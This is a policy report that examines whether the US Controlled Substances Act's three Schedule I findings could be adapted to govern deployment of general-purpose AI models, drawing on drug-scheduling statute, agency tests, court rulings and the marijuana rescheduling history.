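# Could the Schedule I test from US drug law decide which general-purpose AI models may be deployed?

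## The three findings for Schedule I, and a version of them for AI models

Schedule I is the most restrictive of the five classes of controlled drugs that the US Congress created in the Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970. It includes heroin and LSD. Doctors cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug, and people may lawfully make or hold one only for federally approved research. Before officials add a drug to Schedule I, they ordinarily have to make three findings: that it has a high potential for abuse, that it has no accepted medical use, and that it lacks accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision.

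In *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, the ethics and finance professor Michael Posner called for federal rules after the company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids. Of the many tests in drug law, the Schedule I test is the one that keeps a substance away from ordinary users altogether. Anyone who thinks some AI models should stay in the laboratory would naturally consider using its three findings to decide which models a company may deploy.

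### What the statute requires

The CSA expressly excludes alcohol and tobacco, and it does not cover most prescription medicines. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the Act, has estimated that controlled substances account for 10 to 11 percent of all prescriptions. According to *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, legislators wanted to keep useful medicines available to patients while stopping trafficking and misuse. They created a closed system of distribution, in which everyone who makes, distributes or dispenses a controlled substance must register with DEA, keep records and guard the stock against theft, though patients need not register. A substance's schedule determines how strict these controls are.

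The wording of the test, in section 812(b)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), is short. For Schedule I, officials must find:

- (A) that the substance "has a high potential for abuse";
- (B) that it has "no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States";
- (C) that there is "a lack of accepted safety" for its use "under medical supervision".

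Placing a drug in Schedule I requires all three findings. Congress did not define "currently accepted medical use", the phrase in the second finding, and the law review note *MDMA and Psilocybin for Mental Health* (2022) traces decades of dispute over DEA's reading of it. Each of the other four schedules has its own three findings.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Third finding | Lawful supply |
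|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Approved research only |
| II | High | Yes, possibly with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence | Prescription, with order forms and production quotas |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Prescription |
| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Prescription |
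| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | For a medical purpose; the CSA itself demands no prescription |

Fentanyl and cocaine are in Schedule II, anabolic steroids in III, phenobarbital in IV, and some weak codeine preparations in V.

The first two rows have the same entry under potential for abuse. Heroin and fentanyl are on different schedules because fentanyl has an accepted medical use. That finding determines whether any patient can have the drug at all. Many of the other controls are the same for both drugs. Distributors need a written order from the recipient, DEA caps annual production, and manufacturers must keep the drugs in a safe, steel cabinet or vault. Criminal penalties also overlap between the schedules, with ten years to life for trafficking in large quantities of either heroin (Schedule I) or cocaine (Schedule II).

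In the third column of findings, the first row covers safety under supervision, and the remaining rows cover dependence. No row fits a substance with a low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and this omission has caused problems.

### Who makes the findings

Formally the decision belongs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the head of DEA, an agency inside the Justice Department. Proceedings can begin on DEA's own motion, at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), or on a petition from any interested party. DEA must then ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, a job that HHS passes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 811(c) lists eight factors for the officials to weigh:

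1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
2. what science has shown about its pharmacological effect;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about the drug generally;
4. the history and current pattern of its abuse;
5. how widespread, lasting and significant that abuse is;
6. the risk to public health;
7. how far it produces psychic or physiological dependence;
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a substance already under control.

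None of the eight factors directly covers how useful the drug is. The accepted-use finding accounts for usefulness, so it matters a good deal.

The split between the two departments was a compromise. The Senate's 1970 bill gave the whole decision to the Attorney General, who only had to obtain the "advice" of the health department (HHS). Doctors, scientists and health officials objected that the questions were largely medical, and the House rewrote the clause so that HHS's recommendations bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters. If HHS recommends against controlling a drug, DEA may not schedule it. The Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024) concludes that DEA is not bound by HHS's overall view on whether a drug has an accepted medical use. It also concludes that HHS's underlying scientific determinations bind DEA until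 formal rulemaking begins, after which DEA owes them significant deference.

Rulemaking involves public comment and an opportunity for a hearing on the record. A court may then review the decision, and DEA's findings of fact stand if substantial evidence supports them. The process is slow, and plaintiffs in a 2019 case documented an average wait of about nine years for decisions on petitions to reclassify a drug. Marijuana, which Congress put in Schedule I in 1970, is the current example, although the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved marijuana products and those under a state medical licence to Schedule III in April 2026. The DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) page has transcripts from eleven days of the rescheduling hearing, and DEA had filed its final brief by November 9, as Angell reported in *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (2026).

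DEA also has faster routes. It can put a substance in Schedule I temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". It then has to consider only the fourth, fifth and sixth factors. The temporary order lasts up to two years, with a possible third, and no court may review it. DEA can also schedule a drug without the usual findings where a treaty obliges the United States to control it.

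Congress can schedule a substance immediately, whether or not it meets the criteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) lists occasions when it has done so, including the original lists of 1970, anabolic steroids in 1990 and a group of synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. DEA cannot create a sixth schedule or a set of controls that the Act does not authorise. Since the Act covers only a "drug or other substance", any schedule for AI models would require new legislation, and Congress could word the findings however it liked.

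### What would go on the schedule

An AI model of the relevant kind is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Some AI models do one job, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. A general-purpose model can perform many unrelated tasks, such as drafting contracts and debugging programs, so its developer does not determine what it is used for. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives a usable definition of strong generality. A strongly general system has a wide scope of application, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. This definition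 includes OpenAI's GPT-4 but excludes AlphaFold.

Such a model may have dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is the standard example, because the flaw a bank's security team wants to find and repair is the same one a thief wants to find to get in.

How much control anyone keeps over these skills depends on how the model reaches its users. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, log it, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them without the developer, and nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. The developer of a hosted model can also limit how customers modify it. Lawfare contrasts OpenAI, which lets customers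 retrain ChatGPT through an interface that restricts what they may do, with Meta's open-weight Llama, from which outsiders made a version called "badLlama" with all the original safeguards removed.

"Deployment" also needs a definition, because several parties handle a model. *Responsibility follows control* describes one developer that trains and tests the model and decides whether and how to release it, and another that builds it into a product, connects it to data and tools, and decides whether a person must approve its actions. Use can also begin before any release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wants the federal government to have visibility into "internally deployed" models, which a company runs for its own work. In the broad sense, deployment covers in-house use, access for selected outsiders, a hosted service open to the public, and publication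 of the weights.

### The three findings reworded

With those terms in place, the Schedule I test translates into three sentences:

1. The model has a high misuse potential, meaning that people could do serious harm with its help that would be much more difficult with the other tools available to them.
2. The model has no currently accepted use.
3. There is a lack of accepted safety for use of the model under qualified supervision.

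The first sentence differs most from the drug-law finding it adapts. Drug abuse mainly harms the person who takes the drug, and dependence is a large part of the worry, whereas misuse of a model mostly harms third parties. The sentence also involves uplift, the usual term in AI safety for how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available. A model that only repeats what is in a public library gives a would-be attacker little uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

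The second sentence drops the words "medical" and "in treatment" because no single profession has the role for general-purpose models that medicine has for drugs. This leaves open whose acceptance counts. The findings cover the whole model, just as those in section 812 cover the whole drug or other substance. The third sentence replaces the doctor with another qualified person, perhaps a security engineer or the head of a licensed laboratory.

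A model that met all three findings would be available for research only. Approved groups, including the developer, could study and test it under secure conditions, but nobody could put it to productive work. On a strict reading, the developer could not even use it to write its own software. The counterpart of Schedule II would let vetted users run the model for stated purposes, with records of each use in place of order forms and possibly limits on volume in place of quotas. By Posner's account, Anthropic initially shared Mythos with more than 40 organisations while delaying public release, which resembles this level, although the company adopted the restriction itself. Schedules III and IV might allow wider access with identity checks, and Schedule V might allow general release through a hosted service with light record-keeping. Dependence, the third finding for all four lower schedules,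 has no obvious AI counterpart, so the lower levels would have to rank models by misuse potential alone.

Open weights fit badly in every schedule. A closed system depends on a registered handler at each step, and a downloaded file has none. Publishing weights would make sense only for a model outside the schedules.

The AI version would also need someone to do the work of HHS and DEA, but no US agency currently has that power. The White House's 2026 executive order on frontier AI (the most capable models) set up a voluntary evaluation process. The Cato Institute notes that, under the order's text, this process is not to be interpreted as pre-release vetting or licensing.

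### Has anyone proposed this?

No one appears to have proposed the test in this form. The Future of Life Institute comes closest, with risk tiers "akin to the five-tier U.S. classification of drugs". Its tiers run from 0 to 4, with 4 the strictest, whereas Schedule I is the strictest drug schedule. A system's place in tiers 0 to 3 depends on how many of three traits (autonomy, generality and intelligence) it has to a high degree. A system with one strong trait would need safety audits before deployment. With two, national authorities would have to approve an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm, and with all three, the developer would have to supply a formal mathematical verification that the system meets its specifications. Tier 4 is a ban, pending international agreement, on systems that use more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations in training or 10<sup>20</sup> per second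 in operation. A system's tier doesn't depend on what people use it for or how much they rely on it.

Rabil's personal essay *Inference Is Adderall for Computers* calls for a "scheduling framework" for AI, with licensed production, controlled distribution and "dosage limits proportional to capability". It compares inference to a medicine that doctors prescribe every day, which points to the schedules for drugs with an accepted use, and it does not discuss the three findings. Posner's case rests on the lack of a federal regulator able to set guardrails for new technologies with dangerous side effects, which is an argument for oversight in general. The three-sentence test above is therefore this report's own, built for analysis, and its faults should not count against any of these writers.

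The main difficulty with applying the test to AI is that general-purpose models, including dangerous ones, have many accepted uses. The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) observes that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. The breadth that makes a model hard to make safe also makes it useful to many people for ordinary purposes. If one accepted use is enough to defeat the second finding, a model could have the highest misuse potential ever measured and still fall outside Schedule I. If Congress removed the second finding to cover such a model, the test would lose the criterion that separates heroin from fentanyl in the drug schedules.

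## How agencies and courts have read the three findings

Whether a single accepted use keeps a drug out of Schedule I depends on what counts as accepted, which Congress never defined. The only words it defined in the Schedule I findings are "United States". DEA and the health department (HHS) have since adopted different tests for accepted use. Judges have rejected all of one DEA definition and part of another. A new law that copied the wording of section 812 would therefore contain very little of the test that officials apply, most of which comes from agency orders and court opinions.

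### From FDA approval to the five-part test

DEA first defined a drug as having an accepted medical use if the FDA had approved it for sale across state lines under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law on marketing medicines. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, traces this definition to FDA notices of 1982. In those notices, the FDA reasoned that nobody could call a use accepted if it was unlawful whenever the drug crossed a state line, and that without the data a company submits for approval, officials had no basis for judging the drug by medical standards.

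DEA relied on this definition when it put MDMA, or ecstasy, in Schedule I in the mid-1980s. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit rejected it in *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987). The court reasoned that FDA can reject an application for omitting patent information, which has nothing to do with whether the drug helps patients. If no company can patent a substance and profit from it, there may never be an application. The judges added that the CSA promises a hearing before DEA schedules a drug, and that the hearing would be "an empty formality" if the lack of FDA approval already decided the outcome. They also found Congress's intent unclear, so they told DEA to reconsider.

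In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. DEA* (1991), a case about marijuana, the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) reviewed DEA's second attempt to define accepted medical use, a test with eight requirements. The judges found most of it acceptable but objected to three requirements: that the drug be generally available, that standard reference works, journals or textbooks recognise its clinical use, and that a substantial segment of American doctors use it. Schedule I exists partly to keep doctors from easily obtaining a drug, so the court could not see how any drug on it could meet these requirements. DEA could restrict a drug and then cite the resulting lack of use as evidence that doctors did not accept it.

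DEA dropped the three requirements and in March 1992 published the test it has used ever since for drugs without FDA approval. A drug must satisfy all five parts:

1. Chemists must know what the drug consists of and be able to reproduce it.
2. Researchers must have studied its safety adequately.
3. "Adequate and well-controlled" studies must show that it works.
4. Qualified experts must accept it.
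5. The scientific evidence must be widely available.

In 1994 the D.C. Circuit upheld this five-part test as a reasonable reading of the statute. An FDA-approved drug still counts as having an accepted medical use without having to pass it.

The third part matters most. DEA takes it to require randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment, of the quality the FDA demands before approving a medicine. Smaller or less rigorous studies don't count, however many there are. Kreit concludes that the test requires FDA approval in practice, though not in name. The first part is a separate obstacle for marijuana, because the plant's chemistry varies from strain to strain and further research won't change that.

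Schedule I also makes the missing trials harder to run. Researchers need a special DEA registration and FDA approval of the study, and they struggle to find volunteers. Mikos, in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, calls the result the "Tyranny of the Scientists". He names only six drugs that were placed in Schedule I, later won FDA approval and then moved to a lower schedule. Cocaine has been in Schedule II since 1970 and gained FDA approval as an anaesthetic in 2017. The comparison is some evidence that the research controls hold back approval, but it probably overstates their effect, since doctors already used the drugs that Congress put in the lower schedules.

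### Did Congress mean the FDA's standard?

DEA defended the five-part test on historical grounds in its 1992 order. According to the order, each doctor and patient once decided what counted as medicine, often based on anecdote. From 1906 onwards, Congress moved that judgement to scientific experts and federal officials. DEA saw no sign that Congress meant to abandon the existing standards in 1970 and invent new ones for the CSA.

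Kreit replies that the Senate had passed its version of the CSA, with the phrase "currently accepted medical use" already in it, in January 1970, and that the FDA did not issue the regulation making controlled trials compulsory until May. Drug companies fought that regulation in court until the Supreme Court ruled in 1973. DEA's position still has some support, because Congress had required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" since 1962. The words of the third part were therefore existing law when the CSA passed, although the strict reading of them was not.

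Kreit also found that the Senate's bill would have required a "well documented and approved medical use" for Schedule III. The House version replaced this with "currently accepted", which he takes as evidence that Congress preferred acceptance to approval. This is weaker than the argument from dates, because the change came from a list drawn up by a lawyer in the Nixon administration, who gave no reason for it and had described most of his proposals as technical. The new wording is looser, but nothing in the record shows legislators discussing the difference.

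### The health department's two-part test

In October 2022 President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's schedule. HHS replied in August 2023 with a different test. HHS first asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience of using the drug as medicine under state-authorised programmes and, if so, whether credible scientific evidence supported at least one of those uses.

To measure experience, HHS looked at how many practitioners had used the drug, how many state regulators recognised a medical use, and whether that use had gone on long enough to reveal benefits and harms. Marijuana did well on all three. More than 30,000 practitioners were authorised to recommend it to over six million patients, 38 states allowed medical use, and eight state programmes were more than twenty years old.

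Published clinical studies could count as scientific support even if they fell short of the FDA's standard for approving a medicine, and so could a professional society's endorsement. Negative studies, expert advice against the drug and unacceptable safety risks counted against finding such support. The FDA examined seven conditions and found enough support for three: pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea and vomiting.

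Marijuana passed because HHS had relaxed the test; the evidence had changed much less than HHS's conclusion. Mikos points out that HHS still could not find one randomised trial of marijuana that met DEA's standard, and that it described the support for several uses as of "low to moderate quality".

He also doubts that the new test will help any other drug. State medical boards cannot authorise a substance that state law forbids, so widespread experience has to begin with voters or legislators. California legalised medical marijuana in 1996, and the total took another 26 years to reach 38 states. About 90 percent of Americans support medical marijuana, while fewer than a quarter support legalising psychedelics such as psilocybin. Even where a state legalises a drug, doctors, patients and suppliers must take part in something that federal law punishes. Mikos calls this the "Tyranny of the Majority"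 and notes that the D.C. Circuit had rejected a demand for widespread use in 1991. He suspects, without direct evidence, that HHS designed the test to move marijuana and no other drug out of Schedule I. The test would have much the same effect even if HHS had no such motive.

### The 2024 legal opinion and the end of deference

The Attorney General asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, to rule on the two tests. In an April 2024 opinion, the office called DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow". Relying mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words, it reasoned that what practitioners do and what their regulators allow must be relevant to whether the medical community accepts a treatment, and that DEA had ignored both. The office also observed that Congress named the FDA's approval law elsewhere in the CSA when it wanted to rely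 on it. Amendments from the 1980s supported the same conclusion, because they exempted FDA-approved drugs from certain controls and so treated approval as distinct from accepted use.

DEA had objected that state legislatures work less rigorously than federal agencies. The opinion overrode this objection and concluded that a drug has an accepted use if it passes either the HHS test or the existing five-part test. Mikos describes DEA as having accepted the HHS test, but the Attorney General himself issued the May 2024 proposal to move marijuana to Schedule III, and the proposal stated that DEA had not yet decided its position.

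Two months later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the deference that courts had given agencies since a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron. Under that deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even when the judges would have read it differently. A court upheld the five-part test on that basis in 1994. The next court to hear a scheduling case will now have to decide for itself what "currently accepted medical use" means, which no court has yet done.

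Kreit expects courts to reject the five-part test. He is more cautious about its replacement, which he predicts would be closer to the HHS test but not necessarily identical to it. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would also owe no deference to a decision that favoured marijuana, which is why some lawyers who work on rescheduling feared the ruling would hurt their cause.

### A drug with no accepted use and little potential for abuse

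The finding on accepted medical use gets all this attention because DEA treats it as decisive. The statute requires all three findings for Schedule I, but in practice DEA puts any drug of abuse with no accepted medical use there, even if its potential for abuse is low.

The safety finding was the first of the three to lose its independent role. In its 1992 order, DEA reasoned that safety depends on weighing risks against benefits, so a drug with no proven benefit cannot be safe for treatment. The D.C. Circuit had already said, in a footnote to its 1991 decision, that safety raised no separate question. On this view, a drug that fails the accepted-use finding also fails the safety finding.

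DEA uses a different argument to set aside the abuse finding. The other four schedules all require an accepted medical use, so a drug without one can only be placed in Schedule I. DEA therefore calls comparing such a drug's potential for abuse with that of other drugs "inconsequential".

Mikos disputes this reasoning. Section 812(b) forbids officials to place a drug in a schedule unless they make the findings required for that schedule, and Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse. By his count, eight of the statute's fifteen findings, including "no accepted medical use," appear in only one schedule. Suppose a drug has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use, and a risk of moderate physical dependence. DEA would put it in Schedule I because only that schedule is for drugs with no accepted medical use, but the same logic would allow Schedule III, the only schedule for drugs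 that cause moderate physical dependence.

His other textual argument is that Congress can't have wanted DEA to put nearly harmless substances in Schedule I. A Schedule III drug must have less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II. If a Schedule I drug were nearly harmless, no drug could be mild enough for Schedule III.

The courts have been inconsistent. In *NORML v. DEA* (1977) the D.C. Circuit told DEA that medical use was "but one factor to be considered, and by no means the most important one". In 2013 the same court repeated DEA's position without objecting to it or mentioning the earlier ruling. The debates of 1970 also offer some support for DEA. John Ingersoll, who ran the federal narcotics bureau, told a Senate committee that the drugs in Schedule I were there because they had no recognised therapeutic use, "irrespective of the degree of danger". Mikos plays this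 down as one official's brief remark.

He would have DEA weigh all the findings together and, where they conflict, perhaps choose the schedule nearest their average. A drug with no accepted use, moderate potential for abuse and a low risk of dependence might then go in Schedule III. This makes sense as policy. A promising treatment for nausea that is supported by only one good trial does not need the same controls as heroin. In 2009, a panel of experts scored LSD, psilocybin and MDMA as less harmful than some drugs in Schedule III.

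As a reading of the statute, though, his solution has the same defect as DEA's. As DEA pointed out in 2001, Schedule III requires an accepted medical use, so a drug without one fails the findings for that schedule, just as a mild drug fails those for Schedule I. Read literally, section 812(b) leaves a mild drug with no accepted use outside every schedule. DEA gets around this gap by ignoring the abuse finding, while Mikos would ignore the accepted-use finding. Only Congress can properly correct the drafting error.

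### What makes a potential for abuse "high"

Congress took the phrase "potential for abuse" from a 1965 law that let officials control stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens. A 1966 regulation gave four ways to show such a potential, and a House committee copied them into its report on the CSA:

- people take the drug in amounts that endanger their own health or the safety of others;
- significant quantities leak out of lawful supply;
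- people take it on their own initiative and not on a doctor's advice;
- it is a new drug so similar in action to a controlled one that the same problems are likely.

Under the 1965 law, these criteria determined only whether the government should control a drug at all. The CSA needed a scale with four levels, and nobody wrote one. In 1975 William Vodra, the main author of DEA's regulations, listed some of the unanswered questions, including whether damage to the body is worse than damage to the mind, and whether a truck driver who takes stimulants on the job is a less serious case than a teenager who takes drugs at the weekend. According to Kreit, DEA has never tried to answer these questions or explained what separates one level from the next.

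Courts have not required DEA to define a "high" potential for abuse. In *Grinspoon*, the petitioner objected that DEA had no standard for calling MDMA's potential for abuse high. The court acknowledged that the agency's rule did not include one, but upheld the finding because MDMA resembled drugs that DEA had already placed in Schedules I and II.

Without a scale, officials can choose whichever figures they like. For example, when DEA refused a marijuana petition in 2016, it cited the large number of regular users and the vast amount of the drug on the illicit market. It also cited 455,668 emergency department visits involving marijuana in 2011, compared with 258,482 involving heroin. Far more people use marijuana than heroin, so these totals can't show which drug is more dangerous to take.

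In 2023 HHS divided the harms by the number of people who had used each drug in the past year. The ranking reversed.

| Drug | Schedule | Emergency visits per 100,000 users | Poison-centre cases per million users | Hospital admissions per 100,000 users | Users with signs of a use disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | I | 46,281 | 7,201 | 757 | 81% |
| Cocaine | II | 7,119 | 389 | 145 | 30% |
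| Benzodiazepines | IV | not given | 139 | 73 | not given |
| Marijuana | I at the time | 1,529 | 70 | 11 | 30% |

Kreit reports these figures. Per user, heroin led to about thirty times as many emergency visits as marijuana did. Alcohol, which the CSA does not cover, led to 1,715 visits per 100,000 users, slightly more than marijuana. The last column, however, shows that the share of users who met at least two of the eleven criteria for a substance use disorder was no lower for marijuana than for cocaine.

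HHS concluded that marijuana had less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II, and recommended Schedule III. Its own figures arguably supported a less restrictive schedule, since marijuana did better than benzodiazepines, which are sedatives in Schedule IV. HHS offered little explanation except that harm rankings often don't match the schedules. Kreit suspects that HHS still gave some weight to the large number of marijuana users.

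Perhaps the total harm from a drug should count, since the eight factors in section 811(c) include both the scope of abuse and the risk to public health. A rate per user measures the risk to the person who takes the drug, while a total measures the harm to the country. A mild drug with fifty million users can put more people in hospital than a deadly one with fifty thousand. But DEA used the total to measure how dangerous the drug itself is, which is hard to defend, and the same method would rate the most popular AI model as the most dangerous.

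### Who should decide

If the findings are this elastic, it matters a great deal who makes them. Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that Congress intended HHS to decide the scientific and medical questions and DEA to decide the ones about law enforcement. Everyone agrees that HHS can stop DEA from controlling a drug at all. Because the Act makes HHS's scientific and medical recommendations "binding", Marks thinks HHS can also limit which schedules DEA may choose, and that this power lasts through the whole proceeding.

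The legislative history offers some support for Marks's view. Representative Rogers told the House in 1970 that the health secretary could veto moving a substance to a higher schedule for scientific or medical reasons. But the First Circuit took the opposite view in *Grinspoon*, and under the 2024 legal opinion, the recommendations bind DEA only until formal rulemaking starts. Marks puts much of the blame on HHS, which has often adopted DEA's findings when it was supposed to check them. Kreit likewise reports that HHS consistently applied DEA's definitions before 2023.

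Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, agree that DEA should lose the power to schedule drugs. An agency that enforces criminal drug laws has a budgetary reason to keep those laws broad, and they report that DEA has never granted a rescheduling petition that wasn't filed by a drug company. Lawrence was a senior adviser at DEA in 2022 and 2023.

Lawrence and Pozen disagree with Marks about expertise. A toxicologist can estimate how many users of a drug will overdose, but science cannot determine how much weight to give to pleasure, religious practice or the harm from criminal penalties. Those are political judgements, and Lawrence and Pozen want a politically accountable official to make them, ideally the health secretary in person. Policy might then shift from one administration to the next, which they regard as an advantage in a field where decisions almost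 never change, provided that officials consider people who have come to rely on a drug.

Lawrence and Pozen also object to the findings themselves. Section 812 recognises only medical benefit, so officials have no reason to hear from people who value a drug for another purpose or to consider the harms of prohibition. While preparing for the marijuana hearing, the presiding judge turned away patients who wanted to testify, saying "yeah, we're not going to be doing those". They would replace the three findings with a broader weighing of costs and benefits, like the one environmental regulators already use.

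This would bring in evidence that the current test excludes. It would also give officials more discretion, and the history of "potential for abuse" gives reason to worry about how they may use it. Lawrence and Pozen still want to keep the schedules. They argue that when one set of rules covers many drugs, no single industry can easily write the rules to suit itself, whereas tobacco has its own laws and Congress has repeatedly made concessions to the tobacco industry.

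### Marijuana, from 1972 to the 2026 hearing

The effort to take marijuana out of Schedule I began in 1972 with a petition from the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML). DEA refused the petition on the ground that marijuana had no accepted medical use, without considering the other findings, and in 1977 the D.C. Circuit ordered a fuller review. When the dispute returned to that court in the 1990s, the petitioners had conceded that marijuana had a high potential for abuse. Accepted use became the main issue, and the case no longer raised the question of how to schedule a drug with a low potential for abuse. In 1991 the court sent the matter back to DEA again, and DEA produced the five-part test. The court's 1994 decision ended the proceedings after 22 years and four appellate opinions, with marijuana still in Schedule I.

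DEA turned down further petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016. The present attempt began with President Biden's request in October 2022 and reached a formal proposal in May 2024, which was quick by comparison. It then stalled over who could take part in the hearing. Far more groups applied than DEA admitted. A veterans' group and a Cherokee marijuana entrepreneur went to court over their exclusion, and some participants accused DEA officials of improper contact with opponents of the change. In January 2025 the judge cancelled the hearing a week before it was due to begin and let the complaining parties appeal to the head of DEA. The judge later retired, and no one replaced him.

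In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to finish rescheduling marijuana as fast as the law allowed. On April 28, 2026, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche ended the stalled proceedings and announced a new hearing, to open on June 29 and end by July 15. A separate order issued that day moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III, but it relied on the CSA's treaty clause and did not apply the three findings.

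That hearing is over, and DEA has filed its final brief. Kreit thinks a lawsuit is very likely whichever side loses, and warned in the spring that the process and any litigation could take years. Mikos has questioned whether opponents of rescheduling could show the personal injury that a court requires before hearing a challenge. If a case goes ahead, judges will have to define "currently accepted medical use" for themselves for the first time since Congress wrote the phrase in 1970.

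## Why a single accepted use defeats the Schedule I finding

However a court defines "accepted", the logic of the test stays the same. Section 812(b) of the U.S. Code requires all three findings for Schedule I, and the AI version inherits that structure. For a model *m*, let:

- H(m) mean that *m* has a high misuse potential;
- A(m, u) mean that *u* is an accepted use of *m*;
- S(m) mean that there is accepted safety for using *m* under qualified supervision.

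Officials may bar *m*, which here means keeping it to approved research, only if

H(m) ∧ ¬∃u A(m, u) ∧ ¬S(m)

A Schedule I finding would require that a model have high potential for misuse, have no accepted use, and lack accepted safety for use under supervision. All three must be true, and the second covers every use of the model, so one accepted use makes it false. Under this test, officials could therefore never bar a general-purpose model that had even one accepted use, however high its potential for misuse.

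Suppose, for illustration, that each possible use of a model has an independent 1 percent chance of being accepted. A model with one use then has a 99 percent chance of meeting the no-accepted-use finding. With 100 uses the chance drops to 37 percent, and with 500 it is below 1 percent. Real uses are not independent, but a model that can do more is still harder to bar. New skills often increase the potential for misuse too, but one accepted use defeats the finding however great that potential is.

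A use that experts accept only "with severe restrictions" is also enough to defeat the finding, because section 812 puts drugs with such a use in Schedule II. A dangerous model with such a use would still face the AI counterpart of Schedule II controls, but officials could no longer keep it in the laboratory.

DEA tends to let accepted use decide the whole question. That drops the first and third terms, high potential for abuse and lack of accepted safety, and leaves only ¬∃u A(m, u), meaning that the model has no accepted use. Officials would then bar new models with only slight misuse potential because no use had been accepted yet, and they still could not bar a dangerous model that had an accepted use in schools.

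### One model under both readings

A hypothetical model called Mentor tutors children in algebra and writes software, but it can also guide a person with no laboratory training through producing a dangerous virus. If its potential for misuse is high and nobody accepts it as safe even under supervision, whether it belongs in Schedule I depends on the second finding, that it has no accepted use.

Suppose Mentor has been on sale for a year. Applied to AI, HHS's two-part test would require widespread experience with the model and some credible evidence for at least one use. Mentor meets the first part because millions of pupils and programmers have used it. A few favourable classroom studies are enough for the second, since HHS did not insist on controlled trials. Mentor therefore passes on tutoring alone, and the officials never consider the virus. This lenient reading may not last. According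 to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), the FDA told federal auditors that its two-part test was never meant to be the standard.

DEA's five-part test is harder to pass. Mentor does well on the first part, because anyone with the weights can make an exact copy, whereas marijuana varies from plant to plant. The trials are the obstacle, because Mentor's developer would have to assign pupils at random to Mentor or to ordinary lessons, wait for the exam results, publish them and persuade the experts. If the trial showed that Mentor teaches algebra well, Mentor would have an accepted use and could be deployed outside the laboratory with its knowledge of virology intact, because even this stricter test requires no evidence about the virus.

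### Models that nobody has used yet

Now suppose Mentor is finished but unreleased. Nobody outside the company has studied it, so it has no controlled trials, expert acceptance or published evidence. It therefore fails the strict reading, as does every other unreleased model, dangerous or harmless. They all fail the lenient test too if it is read literally, because nobody has yet had the widespread experience with them that it requires. An agency could count experience with Mentor's predecessor, but the predecessor may have lacked the skill that makes Mentor dangerous.

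New medicines avoid this problem because a second statute, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, keeps them off the market while companies test them. Under section 811 of the U.S. Code, if a new stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen appears to have abuse potential when its maker applies for approval, HHS reports this to the Attorney General. Once the FDA has approved the drug and HHS has recommended a schedule from II to V, the Attorney General has 90 days to issue a rule, which takes effect immediately. The medicine therefore has an accepted use by the time it enters the schedules. No US agency approves general-purpose AI models, so a new one has no comparable way to acquire an accepted use.

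"No accepted use" can mean that experts examined the uses and rejected them, or that nobody has looked. Drug law can treat both cases alike because a company could not sell the unapproved drug anyway, but AI companies may release a model unless some law stops them. If officials treated a lack of evidence as a lack of accepted use, the test would become a licensing system for every model with high misuse potential. If they presumed acceptance until someone objected, they would almost never find that a model had no accepted use.

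Waiting for evidence also has greater drawbacks for AI than for drugs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observes that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, which suits product-by-product regulation, and that frontier AI is the opposite. Its example is OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. A trial that followed pupils through a school year could easily finish after the company had replaced the model being tested.

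Emergency scheduling is a poor substitute because it depends largely on a record of actual abuse, which an unreleased model doesn't have. By the time the model had such a record, its weights might already be public.

### Two models with the same danger

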